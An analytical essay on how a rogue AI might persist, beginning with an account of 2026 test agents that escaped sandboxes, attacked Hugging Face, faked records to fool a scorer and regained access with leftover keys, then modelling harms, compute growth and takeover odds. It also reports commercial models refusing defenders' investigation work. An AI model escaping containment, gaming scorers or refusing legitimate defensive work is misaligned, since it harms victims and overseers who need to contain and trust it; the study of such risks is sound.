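The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence of how quickly people can detect and contain AI agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were in sandboxes, or isolated virtual computers, and many had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report give the following sequence of events.

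| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in earlier training runs exploited a server to reach the internet; around this time, an internal team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff advised that stopping the test was not necessary |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the server offline after an outage and began repairs |
| 7–8 July | Tests resumed, and agents regained internet access |
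| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and connected its agents to the attack |
| 23 July | OpenAI had shut down work using the main model and its close relatives, and locked down their weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI had found and shut down one more version |

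METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack 12 days after they regained internet access on 8 July and 55 days after the first known breach in May. It took this long partly because OpenAI did not act on information it already had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or did not act on several warnings, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage did not understand the importance of the message board.

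This was still much faster than the 20 months that an average group survives in the model if p is 0.05. But the agents were conspicuous and were not mainly trying to hide from people. METR found that they had researched ways to falsify records of their own actions to fool the test's automated scorer. About 7% of the records it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. Agents that used the same methods to deceive investigators might take longer to find.

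The repairs in early July also show how a problem can return after a clean-up that seemed to work. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. When it restarted the tests, agents found another weakness and built a new board within about a day. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. The problem could return without a hidden copy of a model because OpenAI was still running agents that could exploit what remained.

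Several things ended the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company also rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen passwords and keys. But METR found that activity had already begun to wind down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and it did not know why they had ended. After OpenAI identified the problem, it stopped the tests, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

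AI also helped the defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted monitoring first flagged the attack, and that AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers. Defenders with capable AI may therefore be unable to use it in an emergency unless they have prepared for one.

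OpenAI paid for the compute, so the incident was not a case of self-financing. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents ran commands on outside machines, including 41 of Hugging Face's servers, but the models generating those commands were running at OpenAI, which could stop them all.

A rogue AI with its own weights and income would not have this single point of failure. Even though OpenAI controlled the weights and the computers that ran them, it took six more days to find the last version after shutting down the others. Finding copies on machines with many owners would probably take much longer, and nobody could be sure they had found them all.

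## How much harm mere persistence would do

A rogue AI that nobody could eradicate might do great damage or hardly any. Civil wars offer some guidance, because economists and health researchers have measured what happens to countries whose governments go years without defeating rebels.

### What long civil wars cost

*Breaking the Conflict Trap*, a World Bank study (Collier, Elliott and colleagues, 2003), reports that countries grow about 2.2 percentage points a year more slowly during civil war than in peacetime. After a typical seven-year war, incomes are around 15% lower than they would have been, and about 30% more people live in absolute poverty. The income lost during the war totals about 60% of a year's GDP. Poor countries are more likely to have civil wars, so some of them might have grown slowly anyway.

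Paying for the war explains only a small part of this loss. The average developing country spends 2.8% of GDP on its military in peacetime and 5% during a civil war. Seven years of the extra spending would permanently reduce income by about 2%. Most of the remaining loss comes from violence and fear. Fighters wreck roads, ports and power stations, while people flee, move their money abroad and stop investing. During Uganda's long period of disorder, subsistence activities grew from 20% to 36% of the economy as people retreated into work that was less exposed to violence.

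Much of the harm continues after the fighting stops. Military spending still averages 4.5% of GDP in the first ten years of peace. Infant mortality rises by 13% during a typical five-year war and remains 11% above its original level for the next five years. In 1999, people lost about 8.0 million years of healthy life to wars that had ended between 1991 and 1997, mainly through disease, compared with 8.4 million to wars still in progress. *Development Consequences of Armed Conflict* (Gates, Hegre and colleagues, 2012) estimates that a conflict with 2,500 battle deaths reduces life expectancy by about a year and deprives an additional 1.8% of the population of drinking water.

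War also drives people from their homes. In 2001 the UN refugee agency helped about 12 million refugees and 5.3 million people who had fled within their own countries. By the end of 2024, it counted about 123 million people displaced by war, persecution or other violence. The 2024 figure is not directly comparable with those from 2001, because it includes people the agency does not help. It also includes people displaced by wars between states, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

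### Long wars are not always the worst

Averages for civil wars are a poor guide to any particular long war. In Fearon's data, wars with few deaths a year lasted nearly twice as long as very deadly ones. But multiplying yearly deaths by average length gives roughly 7,500 deaths per war for the first group and about 320,000 for the second, more than 40 times as many.

The harm a conflict does depends on its intensity and on how well the society can absorb the damage, as well as on how long it lasts. Northern Ireland is an extreme example of a long, low-intensity conflict. Fearon dates it from 1969 to 1999 and notes that it barely reached his minimum of 100 deaths a year. Britain remained a rich country throughout. In Rwanda, by contrast, the 1994 genocide killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

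Fearon thought some rebellions too small to be worth ending, but rebels who fund themselves with contraband may also grow numerous enough to be a national disaster. When UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement funded by diamonds, disbanded, more than 90,000 of its former fighters went through a demobilisation programme, according to Collier and Hoeffler (2012) in *High-value natural resources, development, and conflict*.

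An AI that supported itself through fraud would not burn villages or drive families into refugee camps, so the World Bank's figures do not apply to it. They do suggest that the money an attacker takes can be a small part of the harm it does. Fear of a rogue AI might lead companies to disconnect useful systems and people to avoid online banking, much as Ugandans retreated into subsistence work. The harm from such a retreat would depend on both what the AI did and what people believed about it.

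### What it would take from victims

The easiest harm to estimate is what the AI would steal to fund itself. If theft were its only income and it lost 40% of what it stole to frozen accounts and middlemen, as in the earlier break-even calculation, it would have to steal about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on compute.

The table applies this ratio to the chip rents that Air and colleagues gave. It compares the result with the $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2025 (Help Net Security, *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark*, 2026).

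| Chips the AI rents | Yearly rent | Yearly theft needed | Share of losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100 | $9,000–18,000 | $15,000–30,000 | Almost zero |
| 1,000 H100s | $22–35 million | $37–58 million | 0.2–0.3% |
| 10,000 H100s | $219–350 million | $365–583 million | 1.7–2.8% |
| 100,000 H100s | $2.2–3.5 billion | $3.7–5.8 billion | 17–28% |

An AI on a single chip would need to steal about as much each year as the average victim loses. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports 1,008,597 complaints, with an average loss of about $20,700. Even an AI with 10,000 H100s would steal less than a seventh of the increase in reported losses between 2024 and 2025. An AI with 100,000 would come closer to rivalling human criminals, but it would be hard to hide because its chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, enough for more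 than 50,000 American homes.

Its thefts would be larger relative to losses from scams that already involve AI. The FBI counted these scams separately for the first time in its 2025 report, which recorded 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). An AI with 10,000 H100s could add 41% to 65% to those losses.

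Reported losses leave out much of the damage. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, more than seven times the FBI's figure (beSpacific, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes*, 2026). Ransomware victims reported only $32.3 million in losses to the FBI, but many left out the cost of downtime and repairs (Security Point Break, 2026). If every dollar the AI stole caused another four dollars of disruption, an AI with 10,000 H100s would cost its victims up to $2.9 billion a year, about 2% of the Consumer Federation's estimate.

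These sums cover only what an AI living by theft would need for its rent. One that did honest freelance work might steal nothing, while one that wanted money for other purposes could steal far more than it needed to survive.

### What it would do with the money, and for whom

The cost of running an AI doesn't show how much damage it could do. In 2017 a malicious program called NotPetya, which the US government blamed on the Russian military, spread through company networks around the world. It caused about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate but earned almost nothing in ransom. An AI could similarly do enormous damage with a small income, or spend a large income on something harmless, such as proving theorems. Nobody can estimate the harm an AI would do with its income without knowing its goals.

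A rogue AI could also help others do harm. Collier and colleagues found that 95% of the world's hard drugs came from countries with civil wars, where traffickers could use territory that no recognised government controlled. They point out that Al Qaeda based itself in Taliban-held Afghanistan and used the war in Sierra Leone to profit from diamonds and store its wealth. An AI outside the law could similarly sell hacking or fraud services to people commercial AI companies would turn away.

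The harm from such services depends on what the customers could do without them. A rogue AI based on a downloadable model would add little harm, because criminals can run the same model themselves. A stolen copy of a leading model might add much more, especially if it helped someone make a biological weapon.

Rare disasters of this kind make any estimate of the total unreliable. Suppose the AI's help could lead to an attack that would kill 10 million people. The average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year if the annual chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000, but 100 if it were 1 in 100,000. No data on cybercrime could show which figure is closer to the truth.

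### The price of permanent defence

Defending against a rogue AI could easily cost more than the AI stole. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so raising security spending by 0.1% of GDP would cost about $30 billion. That exceeds all the cybercrime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. During a civil war, military spending rises by an average of 2.2% of GDP.

It would be hard to say how much of this spending was due to the AI, because the same precautions would also stop human criminals. If the precautions prevented a tenth of American cybercrime, they would save about $2 billion a year by the FBI's figures or $15 billion by the Consumer Federation's. Much of the spending would be worthwhile even if no rogue AI existed.

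The harm from restrictions on ordinary life is harder to estimate. Governments might require cloud companies to report what their large customers run, and network operators to inspect transfers big enough to contain a model's weights. They might track the ownership of advanced chips or ban the publication of capable models. These measures would make a rogue AI easier to find, but they would also expose private activity and make legitimate research harder.

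Under Gruetzemacher's rule that emergency measures should stay until the threat is gone, such restrictions could last indefinitely if nobody could be sure that the last copy was gone. Governments could decide to tolerate the remaining risk, as they do with small rebel groups, but officials might fear being blamed if the AI returned.

### The case for a bearable nuisance

The most optimistic view is that people would live with a rogue AI as they already live with cybercrime. The amounts it would need to steal are small compared with existing losses, and banks and police have ways to recover stolen money. An FBI team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal in the 3,900 cases it handled in 2025, according to Security Point Break.

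A self-financing AI also has a reason not to cause a general collapse, because it needs electricity, working data centres and money that someone will accept to survive. But rebels depend on the local economy too, and that does not always stop them from destroying it. Mozambique lost about 40% of its fixed capital in agriculture, communications and administration during its civil war.

A loss that is small for a country can also be severe for the people who bear it. Americans over 60 reported losing about $7.7 billion to cybercrime in 2025, up 37% from 2024, according to HSToday. An AI that chose the easiest victims could ruin thousands of households without noticeably affecting the economy.

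### The case that defence would do more harm

A second view is that the response would change society more than the AI would. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a cycle in which governments expand surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments expand it further. Even people who aren't being watched may avoid saying what they think because they believe they could be. Powers that governments acquire to hunt a hidden AI could outlast the hunt or serve other purposes. Kasirzadeh points to Greece, where a phone-hacking campaign targeted opposition politicians, and to Poland, where the spyware Pegasus was used against civil society groups.

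This outcome is more a political choice than a result of the AI's persistence. Gruetzemacher recommends some defences that restrict machines instead of watching people, such as hardware that lets autonomous systems act only with cryptographic authorisation and physical switches that let humans shut down energy infrastructure. Governments may also do too little, as they sometimes do against small rebellions.

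### The case for slow catastrophe

The most pessimistic view is that damage that is tolerable in any one year could add up to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. She calls this accumulative risk and contrasts it with a sudden disaster caused by a very powerful AI.

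She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Networks of hijacked household devices have been attacking power grids and communications. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, and distrustful governments fail to cooperate and drift into war.

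A persistent rogue AI could contribute to several of these problems and might carry out the final attack. But most of the damage in the scenario comes from other AI systems and the people and governments that use them. The scenario therefore gives a reason to worry about a rogue AI in an already fragile society, but it does not show that persistence alone would make a society fragile.

How much damage accumulates depends on how fast society can repair it. Suppose a rogue AI adds one unit of damage each year, and society repairs 10% of the existing damage. The total levels off at about 10 units. If society repairs only 5% a year, the total levels off at about 20. If collapse begins at 15 units, the first society never reaches that point, however long the AI survives, while the second reaches it after about 27 years.

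Evidence from civil wars suggests that repair is slow but possible. Uganda recovered unusually quickly, yet Collier and colleagues report that ten years after its civil war, income per person had barely returned to its level in the early 1970s. A rogue AI might make recovery harder by continuing to attack. If the AI also weakened the institutions that carry out repairs, the rate of repair would fall as the damage grew, and a stable situation could become unstable.

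To the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the way COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a local problem can spread quickly, but most economies recovered, so it is weaker evidence that such shocks cause permanent collapse. She describes a way that catastrophe could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. She also acknowledges that researchers still need to test her hypothesis with simulations and find warning signs that society is approaching a threshold.

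### Whether permanent harm is existential

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition also requires either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A rogue AI that stole a few hundred million dollars a year forever would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition, because the harm would be permanent but not severe enough.

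*The AI Risk Spectrum* reserves "catastrophic" for harms that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery. A rogue AI that was only a permanent nuisance does not fit this definition neatly, because it might affect few people and never end. Bostrom's classification, which the same work reproduces, fits better because it rates a harm's scope and severity separately. A rogue AI that troubled every future generation without ruining people's lives would have the widest possible scope but only "endurable" severity.

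A small permanent loss can add up to a large one. A typical civil war costs its country 60% of a year's income over seven years. If a rogue AI cost the world 0.1% of its income every year, the losses would take 600 years to reach the same share of world income. People who discount the future would count much less of that total than people who care equally about all future generations.

The classification would change if permanent defence kept humanity from ever using technologies on which much of its future depended, or if slow damage ended in irreversible collapse. Ord uses "catastrophe" for a single decisive event, and Kasirzadeh argues that this usage overlooks collapse from accumulated damage. Their dispute is about the word, since a collapse after fifty years of damage would be just as permanent as a sudden one. Gruetzemacher notes that permanently losing control of an AI would not necessarily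 cause a catastrophe, but he thinks it would probably lead to a worse future that people could not undo.

### Warnings and habituation

A visible rogue AI might also do some good by persuading people to take stronger precautions against more dangerous ones. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released, disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. Within weeks, the US Defense Department funded the first computer emergency response team. A rogue AI that stole money but killed nobody could have a similar effect, and if it helped prevent a later takeover, the benefit could far outweigh the harm from the thefts.

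But people might get used to a persistent AI instead. The Morris worm was a sudden shock, whereas the AI would be in the news for years. Reported cybercrime losses rose by 26% in 2025, and most people carried on using the internet much as before. If damage from a rogue AI rose at a similar pace, each year might seem only slightly worse than the last, and strong action might never seem urgent.

The rogue AIs that survived longest might lead people to underestimate the others. An AI that caused a major disaster would provoke an intense effort to destroy it, while one that stole little and avoided publicity would be more likely to last. After living with such an AI for ten years, people might conclude that rogue AIs in general were manageable and prepare for the next one as if it would be equally restrained.

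## Whether a rogue AI's money would turn into strength

A rogue AI that stole little while it was poor might behave differently with more money. The third step of the argument assumes that money would help it hide more than it would help it attack, as seems to be the case for many rebels. But rebels need other people to turn money into strength, and an AI might not.

Suppose a rebel group sells gems for $10 million. If dealers and border guards take 40% and commanders keep 30% of the remainder, the group has $4.2 million left for the war. It spends this on whatever weapons the black market offers and on recruits who, as Weinstein argued, may have come only for the pay. A rogue AI would also lose money to middlemen, but it could spend everything else on running more copies of itself, buying better chips or training a better model.

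### More copies

Extra copies add labour but not always ability. They help most when a copy can tell that it has succeeded. If one copy has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a bank's software, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred copies trying independently will find it, and a 99% chance with five hundred. But if the model misjudges how the bank will react to a theft, all five hundred copies will probably make the same mistake.

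METR found that agents are much better at checkable work than at strategy or stealth, so money would probably improve an AI's hacking more than its planning. This counts against the third step, because an AI can use hacking to attack as well as to earn money. More money might make it better at breaking into systems but no better at staying hidden afterwards.

Some work also has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must follow one another, a hundred copies can finish it about nine times as fast as one copy, and no number of copies can finish it more than ten times as fast. Running more copies of an AI doesn't make a payment clear or an accomplice reply any sooner.

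However, the AI could also pay for each copy to work longer on a problem. Bollinger and colleagues noted that an agent's abilities increasingly depend on the compute it uses while running. Money could therefore buy some ability as well as labour, even if the model's weights stayed the same.

### Scarce and visible hardware

Buying chips is a rogue AI's closest equivalent to rebels buying arms. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100 chips, of which perhaps 16 million were in operation.

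A few large companies own most of these chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can also locate many of the buildings that house the chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, and governments could presumably find more.

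This would restrict a large rogue AI much more than a small one. The remaining 29% is still 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents, so an AI trying to get 2,000 would need less than 0.05% of them.

Trade records also suggest that large quantities of chips can be sold illegally. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this gap as consistent with the smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. But smugglers have companies, warehouses and customers who want to install the chips. A rogue AI that bought hardware this way would depend on people at every stage.

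A rogue AI would also be competing for chips with some of the world's richest buyers. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely reason was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply capacity. This shortage might help the AI if it sold honest work, since customers would pay more, but it would also make every new copy more expensive.

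### Research and training

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running one. The largest training run listed by Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations per second but in practice might average 40% of that. At this rate, 2,000 H100s would need about 20 years to repeat the run. The training compute used for leading models has also grown about fivefold each year since 2020, so the AI would still be training a model of Grok 4's size long after its rivals had moved on to larger ones.

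Even this leaves out most of the work, because companies first use compute on experiments, on artificial training data and on models they never release, as Denain and Wu point out in a piece for Epoch AI. A rogue AI could avoid some of these costs by following published methods. It could also train an existing model further, which might make that model better at fraud or hacking at a tiny fraction of the cost of a new one.

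Training is also hard to hide, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and companies usually put them in the same building or on the same campus. Researchers have trained smaller models on chips that are far apart, but slow connections make this harder as models grow. A rogue AI that gathered 2,000 H100s in one place would create a target drawing at least 1.4 megawatts, while one that scattered them would find it much harder to improve.

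Better methods could matter more than extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. An AI that discovered such improvements and kept them secret could become much stronger on the same budget. But its human-run rivals would be looking for the same improvements with far more compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 870 times as many as an AI with 2,000. Even SpaceXAI, which had the fewest of the five leading developers that Epoch AI compared, had about 300 times as many as that AI.

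### Growing faster than everyone else

An AI's compute matters mainly in relation to what its opponents have, so an AI that grows can still become weaker. Suppose a rogue AI starts with a fraction s of the rest of the world's compute. If its own compute multiplies by g each year and the rest multiplies by w, then after t years the fraction is:

s × (g/w)^t

Suppose s is one ten-thousandth. At the end of 2025 that would have meant about 1,600 to 2,000 H100s, which would cost $35–70 million a year to rent at the prices given earlier. If the AI's compute triples every year while the rest doubles, s grows by a factor of 1.5 a year. The AI would have 1% as much compute as everyone else combined after about 11 years, and an equal amount after about 23. If instead the AI's compute doubles every year while the rest triples, s falls to (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, of its starting value in ten years.

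The table also shows what would happen at rates closer to recent ones.

| Yearly growth of the rogue AI's compute | Yearly growth elsewhere | Relative size after ten years, compared with the start | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 58 times as large | 23 years |
| 2 times | 3 times | 1.7% as large | Never |
| 4 times | 2.6 times | 74 times as large | 21 years |
| 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 0.4% as large | Never |

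The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's latest estimate puts its growth at a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, a rogue AI would have to multiply its compute by 2.6 each year to keep its share. It would also need new chips, because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew even faster, by a factor of 4.6.

An organization can grow faster than the rest of the world. OpenAI's computing power, for example, quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. But OpenAI has investors, around a billion users and a plan to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. A rogue AI would have to grow as fast without being able to sign a contract under its own name.

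The AI's growth rate would depend on its profits, the price of compute and how much of its operation defenders destroyed. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If the AI's rent fell accordingly and it put all its profits into more compute, it could multiply its compute by 2.6 in a year by doubling its spending, which would take a profit of about 6% a month. If defenders also destroyed 5% of its operation each month, it would need about 12% a month to grow as fast. In a year like 2026, when rents rose by 30%, the same growth would take about 11% a month even if defenders destroyed nothing.

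A small operation might earn profits like these, although the AI that METR tested on real business earned nothing. Sustaining them for years would be much harder. To keep the same share of the world's compute for five years, an AI that started with 2,000 H100s would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 each year, reaching the equivalent of about 240,000. Renting that many would cost $1.4–2.2 billion a year, even if a dollar bought 30% more compute each year. The AI would probably run out of easy victims or customers, or attract a much larger hunt, before it could earn that much.

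None of these growth rates could continue for decades either. If the world's compute doubled every year for 23 years, it would grow about eight-million-fold. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI thinks the leading companies could not keep up their recent pace for long without an economic transformation. According to Epoch AI, yearly growth in new capacity has already slowed, from a factor of about 6 in 2023 to about 2.5 since 2024.

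A general slowdown intended to make AI safer could make an escaped AI relatively stronger if that AI kept growing. If everyone else stopped adding compute and the AI's compute still tripled every year, it would reach parity in a little over eight years instead of 23. But governments able to enforce such a slowdown would probably also be better at finding unauthorised chips and shutting off their power, so the AI's gain would depend on whether those controls reached it.

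### Falling behind, and catching up by download

A rogue AI that could not improve would become obsolete even if its income never fell. Defenders would get better software and more capable AI, and the flaws the rogue AI knew how to exploit would gradually disappear. Rebels have this problem to a lesser degree, because an old rifle still works against a modern army in a forest.

However, a rogue AI can download an openly released model, known as an open-weight model, instead of training a new one. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, a slightly wider gap than it had measured in October 2025. For cyber skills, which matter more to an AI that relies on hacking, Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind.

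If these gaps stay about the same, an AI that escaped with the weights of a leading model would lose its advantage after about half a year, when anyone could download a model with similar cyber skills. By switching to the newest open model each time, the AI could then stay roughly half a year behind the leading models for as long as companies kept releasing open ones.

These figures probably understate how far the rogue AI would lag behind its strongest opponents, because they compare models that the public can use, and developers often have newer models they have not released. Defenders could also study any model the AI downloaded and look for weaknesses in advance. The AI might not even have enough chips to run the best open model.

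Changing models could also change a rogue AI's aims, which might be partly in its weights. A downloaded model would not share those aims by default. The AI could pass on written instructions and memories, or train the new model to behave as it does, but it could not be certain that the new model would pursue the same aims. This is a small version of the problem developers face in making AI systems do what they want. An AI that cared about its present aims might prefer to keep an older model it trusted, even if that made it weaker.

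Falling behind would hurt a rogue AI's chances of conquest more than its chances of survival. At the slowest rate in Epoch AI's range, work that costs $60,000 of compute this year would cost under $7,000 next year. An AI that wanted only to maintain its capabilities could therefore survive on less money each year, if it could use the improvements that lower the cost. Its opponents would get the same savings and could use them to become stronger.

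### Would replicating agents improve or stay marginal?

An influential version of the pessimistic case is Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon's 2024 essay, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. It starts from the break-even point, above which copies of an AI can pay for further copies and their number grows exponentially. Segerie expects the number to level off, but thinks the AI could by then be hard to get rid of, like an endemic virus. Segerie and Gédéon argue that if the AI can also adapt to avoid detection and shutdown, people will have passed the point of no return, because natural selection favours AI over humans. Segerie therefore wants a treaty to stop such systems from spreading.

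The expected plateau fits the picture of a persistent but undefeated AI. Segerie relies on adaptation to explain how this could lead to a loss of human control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published the next year, relies more on investment, with stolen money paying for larger projects. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, which Segerie co-wrote in 2025, treats replication as a dangerous capability and discusses self-improvement separately, as a possible cause of sudden jumps in ability. This distinction is useful because an AI could be good at copying itself but poor at improving itself.

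Software that copies itself does not automatically evolve. LaBar, Adami and Hintze, in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, cite computer viruses as an apparent example of replication without the ability to evolve. Natural selection needs copies that differ from each other and pass on their differences, but perfect copies of a model's weights are identical. A rogue AI could create differences deliberately by giving its copies new tools and instructions or by training them further. It could also choose changes that were likely to help instead of relying on chance, so it might adapt much faster than a living species.

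Adaptation would not necessarily make a rogue AI better at conquest. Suppose quiet and aggressive groups of copies each set up new groups at a rate of 6% a month, but defenders destroy 4% of the quiet groups and 8% of the aggressive ones each month. The number of quiet groups then grows by 2% a month, while the number of aggressive groups shrinks by 2%. If the two start out equal in number, the quiet groups will outnumber the aggressive ones by 11 to 1 after five years. Being hard to find would then help an AI survive more than being good at attacking. This would change if aggression brought in enough money or machines to make up for the extra losses.

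The opposing view is that lawful AI with far better funding would keep a rogue AI marginal. Gédéon quotes a critic who argued that, while replicating AIs struggled to survive, people would be deploying millions of other models. The critic was much more worried that some of those models might also be misaligned and that people would give them sensitive work, such as improving AI itself. Gédéon replied that an AI told simply to clone itself as much as possible would not have to compete with the others. It would only have to earn enough to cover its costs and keep spreading, perhaps by infecting ordinary computers and lying dormant there.

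This reply is a good defence of the claim that a rogue AI could survive, but it does not show that the AI would become strong. The critic and Gédéon could both be right if the AI remained a small part of a much larger AI economy. The figures on compute support the critic. OpenAI and Anthropic alone used an estimated 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, at least 1,500 times as much as a rogue AI with one ten-thousandth of the world total.

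Some weak evidence also suggests that defences have kept up so far. Polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents after the release of Claude Fable 5, according to Epoch AI. But three months is a short time, and the company that released the model could restrict how people used it, whereas a rogue AI would have no such restrictions.

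A larger population of lawful AI would protect people only if it worked for them. The critic warns that many deployed models might themselves be misaligned, which makes this less certain. A rogue AI with few chips of its own could become strong by persuading or hijacking agents that run on other people's chips, just as a small rebel group can become dangerous when part of the army defects. The growth of its own compute relative to everyone else's would then be a poor guide to its strength.

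### Whether copies would split or prefer profit

Rebel movements often split, but copies of an AI have less obvious reasons to do so. They would start with the same weights, so they would probably have similar aims. Those aims could diverge as the copies gathered different memories, received different instructions or moved to different downloaded models. A copy that valued its own survival more than the group's success might also refuse to shut down when another copy decided to save money.

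The evidence is limited. The Hugging Face attack shows that hundreds of agents can cooperate without people organising them, but it is little evidence that they would stay loyal for years, because they ran for a short time and did not have to divide any money. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 broke agreements with rival agents, but the test required them to compete.

An AI might also have to choose between unity and safety. Making its groups different and keeping them apart would help protect them from being caught in a single sweep, but would make a joint attack difficult to plan. An AI that split itself up to survive would resemble a rebel movement that is so scattered that the army cannot catch its bands, but its leaders cannot gather for a march on the capital either.

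Some rebel commanders are said to come to prefer profit to conquest, but it is harder to judge whether an AI would. An AI has no use for personal luxuries, but its training could give it a similar preference. An agent trained to increase a bank balance might treat fighting as an expense. One built only to copy itself, like the AI that worries Gédéon, would spend its income on more copies and have no particular interest in governing anyone.

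No experiment has followed a self-financing AI for long enough to show what it would do with a surplus. METR found that no agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, which could reflect either a lack of ambition or a lack of opportunity. A preference for profit would not keep an AI peaceful at every level of strength. A weak AI that wanted money would have good reason to avoid attention, but a stronger one might find that controlling banks or power stations paid better than stealing from them.

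## When a long stalemate ends in victory

A rogue AI too weak to take over this year might still do so later. The Taliban failed to defeat the Afghan government for almost twenty years, then captured Kabul within days. Whether survival is a step towards takeover depends on how the small chances of takeover each year add up, and on whether the AI gains more strength over time than its opponents do.

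### Small chances over many years

In the notation of Fearon's model, α would be a rogue AI's yearly chance of takeover, and β its opponents' yearly chance of eradicating it. If neither ever changes, the AI eventually wins with probability:

α/(α + β)

One side eventually wins, and in that year the odds are α to β. Because a year of stalemate leaves both sides where they were, a longer stalemate delays the result but does not change these odds.

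Suppose that each year the AI has a 1% chance of takeover (α = 0.01) and people have a 0.5% chance of eradicating it (β = 0.005). The stalemate would last an average of 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015), and the eventual chance of takeover would be two in three (0.01 ÷ 0.015). The chance of takeover would be only about 9% within the first ten years and about 35% within the first fifty. Takeover would therefore seem a modest risk to officials who planned ten years ahead, but a probable disaster to people who cared equally about later generations.

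The formula assumes that a victory by either side is final, as does Fearon and Laitin's model, where the winner can permanently eliminate the loser. In Fearon's model, however, defeated rebels can fight again later, and they will eventually win if they keep getting new chances. An AI that could restart from a stored copy after every defeat would be in a similar position.

If eradication is impossible, β is zero and the formula gives a probability of eventual takeover of 1. An AI with a constant 1% chance of takeover each year would then be more likely than not to take over within 69 years. So an AI can remain undefeated forever without winning only if its yearly chance of takeover is zero or falls fast enough. If the chance started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the AI's chance of ever taking over would be just under 10%.

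### When the chances change

Constant yearly chances are a poor assumption because a rogue AI can improve and defenders can learn. Suppose eradication is impossible and the yearly chance of takeover starts at 0.1% and doubles every year. By the tenth year, the yearly chance is 51% and the cumulative chance is about 72%. The cumulative chance after five years is only 3%, so a quiet start would give people little warning. The doubling could not continue into an eleventh year, because the yearly chance would exceed 100%.

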